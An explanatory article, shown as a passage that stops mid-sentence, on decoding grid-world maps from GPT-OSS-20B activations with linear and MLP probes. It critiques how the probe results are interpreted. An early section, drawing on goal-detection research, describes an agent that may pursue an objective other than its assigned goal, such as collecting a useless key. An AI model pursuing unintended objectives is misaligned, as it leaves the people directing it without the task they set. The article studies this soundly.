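# Decoding Cognitive Maps from Language-Model Activations in Grid-World Navigation

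## Grid worlds, activations and probes

A language model can steer an agent through a maze if a program describes the maze in text and prompts the model for each move. As the model processes the text, it produces long lists of numbers. A small classifier trained on these numbers can reconstruct a rough picture of the maze, called a cognitive map, that includes the agent, the goal and some of the walls. Researchers study these maps partly to explain an agent's mistakes. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

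Suppose the goal is three cells to the agent's right, with nothing in between, and the agent moves left. An observer who sees only the moves could conclude either that the agent is not seeking the goal or that it is seeking the goal but is wrong about its location. Watching longer may not settle the question, because both explanations are also consistent with an agent that keeps moving left.

*Introducing Project Telos*, a post by a group that studies how to detect goals in AI systems, gives real examples of such errors. It shows the moves that OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B chose at each square of several 9×9 grids. On one grid, the moves at two neighbouring squares point at each other, so an agent following them would step back and forth forever. On another, two of the moves run into walls.

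A map read from the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) would give the observer a second kind of evidence. If the map shows the goal on the left, the step left was sensible given the agent's mistaken belief about where the goal was. If the map shows the goal in its true place, a mistake about location doesn't explain the step, and the observer has to consider bad planning or a different aim. The Telos group adds that an agent that looks incompetent might be tracking its distance or direction to another target, which would suggest that it is pursuing another objective.

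Even in a toy setting, an agent may be drawn to something other than its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a useless key to the grid. GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers guess that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

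Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, without looking inside it. The method takes a record of actions, assumes that the agent acts well, and works out which rewards would make those actions good ones. The Telos post points out that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, and that the method loses much of its predictive power once the agent may not be fully rational. Arghal and colleagues grant that experiments on behaviour can identify a goal in principle, but only if the agent is an optimal maximiser that generalises perfectly and the experimenter is free to redesign the environment. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions.

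### The grid world

A grid world is a square board of cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In the notation of Arghal and colleagues, # marks a wall, _ an open cell, G the goal and A the agent. A small invented board looks like this, with row numbers down the side and column numbers along the top:

```
  0 1 2 3 4
0 # # # # #
1 # _ _ G #
2 # _ # # #
3 # _ A _ #
4 # # # # #
```

The agent stands at row 3, column 2, or (3,2) for short, and the goal is at (1,3).

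The board is formally a Markov decision process (S, A, T, r, γ), the standard model of an agent whose next state depends only on its current state and action. The states S are the positions on an n×n board, and the actions A are UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT. The transition rule T is deterministic. A move into an open cell or the goal succeeds, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The reward r is what the agent gains, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, a goal d moves away is worth γ^(d−1). This value shrinks as d grows, so the agent does best by taking a shortest path.

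An optimal action is a move that lies on a shortest path to the goal. To find the optimal actions, write into each cell the number of moves that separate it from the goal:

```
  0 1 2 3 4
0 # # # # #
1 # 2 1 0 #
2 # 3 # # #
3 # 4 5 6 #
4 # # # # #
```

A move is optimal exactly when it takes the agent to a cell whose number is one lower. The agent's cell has a 5, and only LEFT leads to a 4. UP and DOWN hit walls, and RIGHT leads into a dead end. LEFT increases the straight-line distance to the goal, so an observer who judged moves by eye would get this one wrong. If two moves both lie on shortest paths, both count as optimal.

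Arghal and colleagues find shortest paths with A*, a search algorithm that always extends the route with the smallest total of length so far and estimated distance remaining. Their estimate is the Manhattan distance, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns to the goal, ignoring walls. For the agent above, the estimate is 3 and the true distance is 5. Because the estimate never exceeds the true distance, the search always returns a shortest path.

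Wall density on their boards ranges from 0, a fully open room, to 1, a maze without loops. The small board above also has no loops. In such a maze, only one route joins any two cells, so each cell has just one optimal action and a random guess among the four moves is right a quarter of the time.

The model sees the whole board in its prompt, a condition known as full observability. It can still form false beliefs about the board, because it has to turn a string of symbols into a usable layout and can get it wrong. Full observability rules out other explanations of failure, such as forgetting a corridor or choosing to explore. The model does fail, and more often on large and dense boards.

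### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model receives text, a program splits it into pieces called tokens. Arghal and colleagues format their boards so that each cell is one token. The model gives every token an initial vector, a list of numbers, and then updates these vectors through a sequence of layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, each vector has 2,880 numbers.

Write h(t, l) for the vector at token position t after layer l. Each layer computes a correction u(t, l) and adds it to what was there:

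h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + u(t, l)

The vector at each position is therefore a running total, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it, and later layers read the result. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one position and one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, which is how it eventually produces LEFT or RIGHT.

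The corrections also carry information between positions through attention, which Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) describe as a kind of memory in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. The model computes pairs of keys and values from each vector. The keys determine which pairs a later position retrieves, and the values supply the content. Retrieval runs only from earlier positions to later ones, so the activation at the wall symbol in the top left corner holds no information about where the goal is on that particular board, because the goal comes later in the text. A token after the board can in principle carry a summary of the whole board, which is why Arghal and colleagues read their maps from positions after the prompt's text.

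Nobody chose the format of that summary. Training produced it, and the 2,880 numbers come without labels.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that takes an activation as input and predicts some property of the environment, such as whether cell (2,3) is a wall. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant, then predicts the answer with the highest score. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe has a hidden layer, which computes intermediate weighted sums and typically replaces the negative ones with zero. The probe then takes weighted sums of the results to score the answers.

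An MLP probe's hidden layer matters when the answer depends on how quantities combine. If one number in an activation, x, equals the agent's row minus the goal's row, a linear probe can detect whether the agent is below the goal by checking whether x is positive. It cannot detect whether the two share a row, because x = 0 lies between the positive and negative values and a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily as x increases. An MLP probe can compute the positive part of x in one hidden unit and the positive part of −x in another. Their sum is the absolute value of x, and the probe outputs yes when the sum is near zero. When a linear probe fails, the activation may therefore still contain the information in a form the probe cannot use.

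Researchers need examples with known answers to train a probe, and these are easy to produce in grid worlds because a program generates every board. The researchers run the language model on many boards, store its activations, and pair each activation with the true contents of the board. An algorithm then adjusts the probe's weights to bring its predictions closer to the truth, while the language model stays unchanged.

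The test uses boards that were not in the training set. A linear probe that sorts cells into five classes from 2,880 numbers has 14,400 weights, and an MLP probe with a thousand hidden units has nearly three million. With that many weights, a probe can memorize part of its training set, so a good score on those boards means little. A good score on new boards means that the activations contain information about the board that the probe can extract. Testing whether the model uses that information to choose its move requires a different kind of experiment.

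### Recall and precision

Asking a probe for the most likely content of every cell yields a decoded map. For the board above it might look like this (an invented example again):

```
  0 1 2 3 4
0 # # # # #
1 # _ G G #
2 # _ # G #
3 # A A _ #
4 # # # # #
```

The map has 22 of the 25 cells right, an accuracy of 88%. This figure overstates the map's quality because 18 cells of the true board are walls, 16 of them in the border. A probe that predicted "wall" for every cell, regardless of the activations, would score 72% without locating the agent or the goal.

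Recall and precision, calculated separately for each class of cell, are more informative. Recall is the share of cells in a class that the probe correctly identifies. Precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct.

| Class | True cells | Predicted cells | Correct predictions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 3 | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| Agent | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
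| Wall | 18 | 17 | 17 | 94% | 100% |
| Open | 5 | 3 | 3 | 60% | 100% |

Neither precision nor recall is very informative alone. A probe that predicted G in all 25 cells would have perfect recall for the goal and a precision of 4%. High recall with low precision, as for the goal in the table, usually means that the probe predicted the goal in several cells, including the true one. The border accounts for most of the 94% for walls. The probe found one of the two walls inside the board, which are the only walls that affect the route.

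The decoded map omits the wall at (2,3), which closes off the right-hand side. RIGHT is therefore a mistake on the true board, but if the goal is at (1,3), it is optimal on the decoded map, where it begins a clear three-move path. Arghal and colleagues look for such mismatches to check whether an agent's errors make sense on its own map.

### Two senses of "cognitive map"

The term "cognitive map" comes from the psychologist Edward Tolman, whose 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" drew on an experiment that he, Ritchie and Kalish had published two years earlier. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes the experiment. Fifty-six rats learned to cross a platform and follow a long runway with several right-angled turns to a reward. The experimenters then blocked the runway and opened 18 new paths that fanned out from the platform, one of which led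 almost directly to where the reward had been. Of the 53 rats that settled on a path, 19 chose the almost direct one and nine chose the next most popular. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned something like a comprehensive map of the space, since a memorised sequence of turns would not have helped them choose among the new paths.

In modern use, a cognitive map is an internal representation of places and the relations between them that does not depend on the animal's current location. An animal with such a map can work out a route it has never taken, even when it starts from an unfamiliar spot or finds its usual way blocked.

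The famous experiment is weak support for it. Duvelle and Grieves found that subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original. They think the wider theory survives because much other behavioural and neural evidence supports it. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman meant the map as a metaphor, and that the explicit idea of a map-like representation in the head dates from the 1970s and the work of John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel. The strong sense of the term requires a layout that supports routes never taken before.

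Arghal and colleagues use Tolman's term "cognitive map" in a weaker sense, for a grid showing a probe's top prediction for the content of each cell. Other work on language models uses the term in a sense closer to Tolman's. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, apply it to a representation that carries over to larger grids and that they test by intervening on the model. Qin and colleagues apply it to structure that lets a model infer relations not stated in its prompt.

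The two senses of "cognitive map" differ widely. Tolman's rats had to infer a direction they had not been shown, whereas GPT-OSS-20B has the complete board in its prompt, so a correct reconstruction may show only that the activations retain some of what the text stated. A reconstruction also contains no routes, so researchers use their own search algorithm to find the best move on it. A model could encode the content of every cell in readable form and still be unable to plan a path, and it could perhaps choose good moves without encoding a layout that a probe can find. To support the stronger claim that the model navigates by the map, an experimenter would have to change the layout inside the activations, for example by closing a corridor, and find that the agent takes the detour. "Decoded map" is a safer name for a probe's output because it leaves open whether the model can navigate by it.

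## How a map is decoded from activations

Arghal and colleagues decode a map by giving a probe some of GPT-OSS-20B's activations and the coordinates of a single cell, then having it predict what that cell contains. The way their linear probe combines these two inputs undermines their conclusion about how the model stores the map.

### The boards and the prompt

The boards come from MiniGrid, a software library for building simple grid environments. They measure 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells on each side, and their wall density is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. To test the agent's behaviour, the researchers generated ten random boards for each of the 30 combinations of size and density and ran the model ten times on each board. They cut off any run that reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, since by then the agent was often stuck moving back and forth. They also set the model's reasoning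 effort to low, because otherwise it would not finish reasoning within 10,000 tokens on large, dense boards.

The model chooses one move at a time. Its prompt contains a key to the symbols, an instruction to use the fewest possible steps, and a small sample board with the agent's and goal's positions written out. The current board comes last, with row and column numbers along its edges.

Spaces separate the symbols so that each cell becomes one token. Without them, the tokenizer might merge three neighbouring walls into one token, and the model would have to infer the number of walls from a single vector. Language models are known to do poorly at similar tasks, such as counting the letters in a word.

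### Where the activations come from

A chat model's input follows a template, a fixed pattern of tokens that shows whose turn it is. After the prompt, the template adds a marker that ends the user's message, a marker that opens a new message, and the word "assistant". Arghal and colleagues take activations at these three tokens from layers 7, 15 and 23 of the model's 24 layers. They also take activations at the same kinds of token after the model has finished reasoning. Most of their results use layer 15 before reasoning, where the maps are more accurate than in layer 7 or layer 23.

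All three tokens come after the board and are the same in every prompt, so the vectors the model first assigns to them contain nothing about walls or goals. If a probe can distinguish layouts at these positions, attention must have carried the information there from earlier in the text.

A probe on the template tokens can succeed only if the model has gathered information about many cells in one place. Activations at the cells' own tokens would make the task too easy. The token for a wall cell is the wall symbol itself, so a probe could label the cell correctly even if the model had done nothing with it.

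The model doesn't need to gather the whole board at the template tokens, however, because each new token of its reasoning can also attend directly to the board tokens. Even if the activations at the template tokens contain no trace of a wall at (2,3), the wall symbol is still in the text, and the model can retrieve its keys and values when it evaluates a move in that direction. If a wall is missing from a decoded map, the probe couldn't extract it from three positions in one layer, but the model may still use it.

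### Training the probe

The researchers join the three vectors end to end, which gives a list of 8,640 numbers for each layer. Call this list h. For each cell of the board, they append the cell's coordinates to h and pair the result with the cell's true content:

([h, x, y], c), where c is agent, goal, wall, open or padding

Take the invented board from the previous section, with x as the row and y as the column:

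```
  0 1 2 3 4
0 # # # # #
1 # _ _ G #
2 # _ # # #
3 # _ A _ #
4 # # # # #
```

The board yields 25 training examples, including ([h, 0, 0], wall), ([h, 1, 1], open), ([h, 1, 3], goal) and ([h, 3, 2], agent). The list h, which describes the board, is the same in all of them because the model processed the board only once. Only the coordinates and the label change, and the coordinates specify which cell to classify.

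A single probe can handle every board size because the researchers treat each board as if it were 15×15 and label the positions beyond its edge as padding. A 7×7 board, for example, has 49 real cells and 176 padding cells. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each size, but they use the general one for their main results.

A board has only one agent and one goal. On a 15×15 board, a probe that missed both could still label 223 of the 225 cells correctly. The researchers prevent this by balancing the classes, repeating examples of rare classes during training. Arghal and colleagues' published code has a setting that balances the classes within each run.

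Balancing the training set can make the probe label too many cells as the goal. Suppose h narrows the goal down to five cells, each equally likely to hold it and otherwise open. Each cell then has a 20% chance of being the goal, and a probe trained on the natural proportions would label all five open. If the board has 100 open cells, a balanced training set includes the goal cell 100 times as often as any given open cell. This multiplies the odds in favour of "goal" by 100, from 1:4 to 25:1, so the probe labels each of the five cells as the goal with 96% probability. A cluster of goal labels may therefore result partly from the training method and partly from vagueness in the activations, and the 96% is not the language model's own confidence.

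Arghal and colleagues train two kinds of probe. The linear probe gives each class c the score

s_c(x, y) = w_c·h + a_c x + b_c y + k_c

where w_c·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and a_c, b_c and k_c are three more numbers that the probe learns. The MLP probe has a hidden layer of 1,024 units. Each unit j computes

z_j = max(0, u_j·h + p_j x + q_j y + r_j)

and the probe scores the classes with weighted sums of the z_j. The researchers first rescale the inputs, then train both probes with AdamW, a standard algorithm that adjusts the weights in small steps. They add weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero that discourages memorization.

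Anyone repeating the work should check the settings, because the sample commands in Arghal and colleagues' repository build an MLP with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, whereas the paper describes one of 1,024 units. The published training data consist of single steps, and the test data of full episodes in which the agent moves across the board.

### Decoding one board

The probe converts the five scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The decoded map takes the most likely class at every cell:

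ĉ(x, y) = argmax_c P(c | h, x, y)

To decode the small board, the researchers would run the model on it once, obtain h, and query the probe with h and each of the 25 pairs of coordinates. The probabilities for five of the cells might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Cell | True content | Wall | Open | Agent | Goal | Padding | Label on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Wall | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Wall |
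| (1,2) | Open | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.01 | Goal |
| (1,3) | Goal | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.01 | Goal |
| (2,3) | Wall | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.01 | Goal |
| (3,2) | Agent | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Agent |

These probabilities produce the three goal labels on the decoded map in the previous section. The probe labels each cell separately, so a map can contain any number of goals or agents. When Arghal and colleagues need a single location for the goal or agent, they take the cell where its probability is highest. In this example, the cell with the highest goal probability is (1,3), the goal's true position, even though the other two goal labels are wrong.

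The map also does not show how close a decision was. The probe gives the wall at (2,3) a probability of 0.31, but the map shows only a goal there.

### The gap between the two probes

The MLP probe labels far more cells correctly than the linear probe. The table gives the scores from the paper Arghal and colleagues published at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the share of an n×n board's cells that lie in its outermost ring, (4n − 4)/n².

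| Board | MLP probe | Linear probe | Share of cells in the outer ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 72.4% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| 9×9 | 69.4% | 28.7% | 39.5% |
| 11×11 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 33.1% |
| 13×13 | 70.7% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| 15×15 | 69.0% | 39.1% | 24.9% |

The MLP probe scores much higher than the linear probe, but the paper and the presentation do not quite agree on the linear probe's scores. In the paper, Arghal and colleagues report that the MLP probe does best on 11×11 boards, scoring 75.7%, and that the linear probe averages 39.1% "in the same setting". In the presentation, 39.1% appears to be the linear probe's score on 15×15 boards. Its score on 11×11 boards is 31.6%, and its average over the five sizes works out to 29.5%.

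Arghal and colleagues conclude from the probes' scores that the model stores information about the board non-linearly. Their discussion says the scores suggest this, while their abstract presents it as a finding. The conclusion follows only if the linear probe could have decoded the map from linearly stored information. In that case, because both probes receive the same activations, one succeeding where the other fails would indicate that the information is in a form weighted sums cannot extract.

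On four of the five board sizes, the linear probe scores below the share in the table's last column, which is a reason for doubt. The sample boards in the prompts have a wall all the way round. If the test boards do too, a probe that ignored the activations and labelled every cell "wall" would score at least that share, and more on boards with inner walls. Balanced training partly explains why the linear probe doesn't do this, since labelling everything "wall" would be right for only one class. Even so, scores this low warrant a closer look at which maps the probe can produce.

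### What the linear probe cannot draw

The following argument is not in the paper, but it needs only the formula for the linear probe. Take a single board, so that h is fixed. The term w_c·h is then a constant, and the difference between the scores for "wall" and "open" has the form

D(x, y) = K + ax + by

D, the difference between the "wall" and "open" scores, varies linearly across the board, so its value halfway between two cells is the average of its values at those cells. If "wall" scores higher than "open" at both cells, it also does so at the cell halfway between them. The same holds for "wall" against every other class. The cells that the probe labels "wall" therefore form a convex region, which contains every cell on the straight line between any two of its members. Rescaling the inputs beforehand doesn't affect this, because the scores keep the same form.

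The outer wall of a board is not convex. On a 5×5 board, (0,2) and (4,2) belong to the outer wall, and the cell halfway between them, (2,2), is inside. A linear probe that labels the first two "wall" must label (2,2) "wall" as well. If it labels all four corners "wall", it must give every cell on the board the same label. If it labels the nine inner cells "open", it can get at most six of the 16 border cells right, for example like this:

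```
An empty room      A linear probe's map
# # # # #          # # # # #
# _ _ _ #          # _ _ _ _
# _ _ _ #          _ _ _ _ _
# _ _ _ #          _ _ _ _ _
# # # # #          _ _ _ _ _
```

This holds for any activation. Even if the model stored the contents of every cell perfectly and in the simplest possible format, the linear probe could not produce a map of an empty room.

Padding causes the same problem for the general probe. If a 7×7 board occupies the top left of the 15×15 area, the padding forms an L around it. The positions (0,7) and (7,0) are both padding, and the straight line between them crosses six cells of the board. A linear probe that labelled all the padding correctly would also label 21 of the board's 49 cells as padding. A 15×15 board has no padding, which may partly explain why the linear probe does best on that size.

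The MLP probe can draw the outer wall with four hidden units:

max(0, 1 − x) + max(0, x − n + 2) + max(0, 1 − y) + max(0, y − n + 2)

This sum is at least 1 on the border of an n×n board and 0 everywhere inside, so the probe needs only the board's size from h to identify the border. Some of the MLP probe's advantage may therefore come from predicting the border, which is the same on every board of a given size. That part of the advantage doesn't show how the model stores a particular layout.

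The convexity argument assumes that x and y enter the probe as two plain numbers, as the paper's notation [act, x, y] suggests. If every row and column had its own on-off input instead, the linear probe could draw the border by adding points to "wall" for the first and last rows and columns. It would still have a worse limitation. The probe adds separate contributions from the activation and the coordinates, so the activation can make "goal" more likely over the whole board but not more likely at one cell than at another.

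No linear probe of this form can correctly decode both of the following 7×7 boards. The first has the goal at (1,1) and an open cell at (5,5), and the second has these two swapped. If M(x, y) is the score for "goal" minus the score for "open", a correct map of the first board requires M to be positive at (1,1) and negative at (5,5), so M(1,1) − M(5,5) must be positive. On the second board, the same difference must be negative. But h contributes the same amount to M at both cells, so its contribution cancels in the subtraction and the difference is identical on the two boards.

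Now suppose that the activation contains the goal's row g and its column k as two plain numbers. This would be linear storage by any standard, and a linear probe trained to predict the row and column would recover them exactly. The linear map probe would still fail on the pair of boards above. The MLP probe would find the goal with four hidden units, which together compute

|x − g| + |y − k|

The distance from the queried cell to the goal is zero only at the goal. A model that stored the board perfectly linearly would therefore produce the same kind of gap that Arghal and colleagues observed. GPT-OSS-20B may still store the board non-linearly, but the gap is not evidence that it does.

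The MLP probe loses most of its advantage over the linear probe when the probes need no coordinates. In the same study, Arghal and colleagues also trained both kinds of probe to predict the length of the shortest path from the agent to the goal, which is one number for the whole board. Before reasoning, the MLP probe was off by 3.16 moves on average and the linear probe by 3.40, but the linear probe accounted for slightly more of the variation in path length, 42% against 40%. Neither probe is accurate, and path length is a much simpler target than a map.

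### A separate linear probe for each cell

The usual way to avoid the problem is to train a separate linear probe for each cell. The score for class c at cell (x, y) becomes

s_c,xy = w_c,xy·h + k_c,xy

Each cell now has its own weights, so the same activation can raise the score for "goal" at (1,3) and lower it at (5,5). The constants alone can make the probes predict walls in the border cells. For a 15×15 board with four classes and 8,640 inputs, the probes have almost 7.8 million weights, close to the MLP probe's total of about 8.8 million, and they need enough training boards to prevent memorization.

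Earlier work on the board game Othello used this approach and gives reason for caution about the same inference. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and one move can change the colour of discs far away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on random games to predict legal moves, giving it only the list of moves and never the board. Arghal and colleagues credit this study as a loose inspiration for their probes.

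Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes with separate weights for each square were wrong on 20.4% of squares, while MLP probes were wrong on 1.7%. MLP probes did not work on a network with random weights, so it was unlikely that the probes were computing the board from the moves on their own. The model seemed to have learned a non-linear representation of the board.

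In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes could recover the Othello board from the model's activations when each square was labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty". Earlier probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. The model predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so the useful distinction is between the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent.

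Algebra shows why linear probes failed on the original labels. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m and t are equal, so a linear probe that computes αm + βt + k should give a positive score when they are equal and a negative score when they differ. In each case, the two possible scores add up to 2k, so k would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. An MLP probe avoids this problem because it can combine m and t nonlinearly. If a linear probe is trained only on black's turns, t never changes, and "black" means the same as "mine". Linear probes trained on only one player's turns were accurate on almost every square.

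Whether a probe can decode the layout of a grid world might also depend on the choice of labels. Arghal and colleagues use fixed coordinates, labeling, for example, whether (2,3) is a wall. A model might instead track walls relative to the agent, such as one row up and one column to the right. Whether (2,3) is a wall would then depend on both the agent's position and the relative layout, and a linear probe could fail for much the same reason as in Othello. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that other encodings of the grid may reveal information that their probes missed.

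Even with one linear probe per cell, a failure to decode the map would be hard to interpret. If an activation stored the goal's row as a single number from 0 to 14, a linear probe could not single out row 7 or detect when the agent and the goal share a row. Successful decoding would be more informative because it would show that the model represents the content of each cell in a linearly readable form. Linear probes have already recovered maze layouts from small transformers trained only on mazes.

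## How much of the grid the decoded maps recover

The MLP probe correctly labels 69% to 75% of a board's cells from activations taken before the model reasons, depending on the board's size. This score combines cells that are hard to guess, such as the goal, with easy ones, such as the outer wall. The results for each class show how much of the decoded map depends on the particular board.

### Results for each class of cell

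Arghal and colleagues report these scores for their general MLP probe at layer 15. Each entry gives recall, then precision.

| Board | Goal | Agent | Wall | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 99% / 30% | 100% / 20% | 83% / 83% | 52% / 81% |
| 9×9 | 93% / 18% | 99% / 13% | 71% / 85% | 66% / 74% |
| 11×11 | 83% / 15% | 85% / 21% | 68% / 87% | 81% / 74% |
| 13×13 | 94% / 9% | 71% / 18% | 69% / 78% | 72% / 75% |
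| 15×15 | 87% / 7% | 72% / 12% | 67% / 74% | 71% / 74% |

The probe nearly always labels the true goal cell "goal", but most of its "goal" labels are wrong. Because each board has exactly one goal, recall divided by precision gives the average number of goal labels per map. This calculation, which is not in the paper, gives about three labels on a 7×7 board and 12 on a 15×15 board. The number of agent labels varies between about four and eight, with no clear trend.

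Despite its 7% precision, the probe locates the goal much better than chance. A 15×15 board has 169 cells inside its outer wall, and the 12 cells the probe picks include the goal 87% of the time, compared with about 7% for 12 cells chosen at random.

### Locating the agent and the goal

Top-1 accuracy is how often the cell with the highest probability of "goal" or "agent" is the right one. Arghal and colleagues also report the average Manhattan distance from all the cells labelled "goal" or "agent" to the true position. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the average distance from always guessing the centre of the board.

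| Board | Top-1, goal | Top-1, agent | Distance, goal | Distance, agent | Distance, centre guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 80% | 83% | 0.78 | 1.04 | 2.4 |
| 9×9 | 52% | 45% | 1.14 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 11×11 | 37% | 42% | 1.45 | 1.10 | 4.4 |
| 13×13 | 40% | 27% | 1.81 | 1.23 | 5.5 |
| 15×15 | 20% | 40% | 2.33 | 1.62 | 6.5 |

The last column assumes the target is equally likely to be in any cell inside the outer wall. With m = n − 2 cells on each side of that area, the average distance from the centre is (m² − 1)/(2m).

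Even the lowest top-1 score, 20% for the goal on 15×15 boards, is far above the 0.6% expected from guessing randomly among 169 cells. Always predicting the same cell would also score below 20% unless the goal was in that cell on at least a fifth of the boards, and Arghal and colleagues describe their start and goal positions as varied.

Small differences between board sizes mean little. The behavioural tests used 60 boards of each size, and the goal does not move during an episode. If the map tests used the same boards, a goal score near 40% has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the rise from 37% on 11×11 boards to 40% on 13×13 boards could easily be chance.

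The paper says the distance between predicted and true locations stays below 2 even on 15×15 boards, and takes this as a sign that errors stay bounded as boards grow. This is true of the agent, whose average distance stays between 1.0 and 1.6. But the goal's distance triples as boards grow, and the paper's table gives it as 2.33 on 15×15 boards. At every size, the goal's distance is about a third of what guessing the centre of the board would give, so it grows roughly in proportion to the board's width.

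On the largest boards, the cells the probe labels as the goal are also not packed tightly around the true goal. There are about 12 of them, and they are 2.3 cells away on average, while 13 cells packed as closely as possible would average 1.5. The labelled patch must therefore be stretched, scattered or off-centre.

Walls affect localisation much less than size does. Between empty rooms and full mazes, the average distance rises from 1.13 to 1.35 for the agent and from 1.25 to 1.76 for the goal.

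### Probes trained on one board size

The separate MLP probes that Arghal and colleagues trained for each board size gave these results (recall, then precision):

| Board | All cells | Goal | Agent | Wall | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 89% | 99% / 79% | 99% / 81% | 85% / 96% | 93% / 81% |
| 9×9 | 79% | 93% / 60% | 97% / 61% | 76% / 86% | 82% / 74% |
| 11×11 | 72% | 50% / 20% | 59% / 24% | 70% / 77% | 74% / 71% |
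| 13×13 | 71% | 40% / 14% | 55% / 22% | 66% / 75% | 76% / 70% |
| 15×15 | 70% | 41% / 10% | 44% / 13% | 65% / 72% | 75% / 71% |

On 7×7 boards, the specialised probe labels only 1.25 cells "goal" on average and almost always includes the right one. The general probe has to label more than three cells to do the same. The activations therefore contain enough information to place the goal almost exactly, and the imprecision in the general probe's small maps comes mostly from the probe itself.

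On 15×15 boards, the specialised probe does little better than the general one. It labels about four cells "goal" and includes the true one 41% of the time, while the general probe labels 12 and includes it 87% of the time, so neither probe locates the goal precisely. The activations may encode the goal's location only vaguely on large boards, or both probes may lack the capacity or training data to extract it.

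To compare the agent's moves with its decoded maps, Arghal and colleagues use the general probe even on 7×7 boards, where another probe produces much sharper maps.

### Differences between layers

The comparison between layers covers 11×11 boards only. Overall accuracy is 71% at layer 7, 75% at layer 15 and 70% at layer 23.

The probe already detects the agent and goal at layer 7, with recall of 84% and 85%. Between layers 7 and 15, their recall hardly changes, but agent precision rises from 9% to 21%, so the average number of agent labels drops from about nine to four. By layer 23, agent precision has fallen to 11% and goal recall to 72%. Wall recall rises to 77% while open-cell recall falls from 81% to 63%, which suggests that the late-layer probe labels more of the board as wall.

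Arghal and colleagues conclude that spatial information is most explicit in the middle of the network and that later layers transform it to compute other things. They tested only three of 24 layers, so the peak could be well before or after layer 15. The evidence for a peak also comes mainly from the agent and goal, because a gap of four or five points in overall accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many cells a probe could get right by default.

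### What a rule can score without the activations

Suppose a rule receives a cell's coordinates and the size of the board, but no activations. The simplest useful rule labels the outer ring "wall" and everything else "open". Its score, which the paper does not report, depends on two assumptions about the boards. The first is that every board has a complete outer wall. The second is that the mazes follow the usual grid pattern, shown here for a 7×7 board:

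```
  0 1 2 3 4 5 6
0 # # # # # # #
1 # _ ? _ ? _ #
2 # ? # ? # ? #
3 # _ ? _ ? _ #
4 # ? # ? # ? #
5 # _ ? _ ? _ #
6 # # # # # # #
```

Apart from the positions of the agent and goal, only the cells marked ? differ from one maze to the next. The boards printed in the paper fit both assumptions. The instructions Arghal and colleagues published with their code cover the probes but not the program that generates the boards, so the assumptions may not hold for every board in the test set.

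An empty 7×7 board has 24 wall cells around the edge and 23 open cells inside, plus the agent and the goal. The ring rule gets every cell right except those two, so it scores 47 out of 49, or 96%.

The rule does much worse on a 15×15 maze. Such a maze has 49 cells that are always passable, in seven rows of seven. Joining them without making a loop takes exactly 48 passages, so 97 cells are passable and 128 are walls. The agent and goal occupy two of the passable cells, which leaves 95 open. The rule gets these 95 right, along with the 56 walls in the ring, and scores 151 out of 225, or 67%. Extending the rule to label "wall" every cell whose row and column numbers are both even adds 36 correct cells and raises the score to 83%, still without any information about the particular maze.

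The next table compares the ring rule with both kinds of MLP probe. The "mixed boards" column is based on the assumption that the number of inner walls rises evenly with the density setting, so boards spread equally over the six densities average half as many inner walls as a maze.

| Board | Ring rule, mixed boards | Ring rule, mazes only | General MLP probe | Size-specific MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
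| 7×7 | 88% | 80% | 72% | 89% |
| 9×9 | 86% | 75% | 69% | 79% |
| 11×11 | 85% | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| 13×13 | 84% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| 15×15 | 83% | 67% | 69% | 70% |

The probes' scores cover boards of all densities, so the first column is the relevant comparison. The general probe scores 10 to 17 points lower than the rule at every board size. The specialised probe scores higher than the rule only on 7×7 boards, by one point.

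This result does not depend on how the density setting works, because the paper's own scores reveal roughly how many walls the test boards have. Let W be the average number of walls on a 7×7 board, which leaves 47 − W open cells. The correct labels in each class must add up to the correct labels overall:

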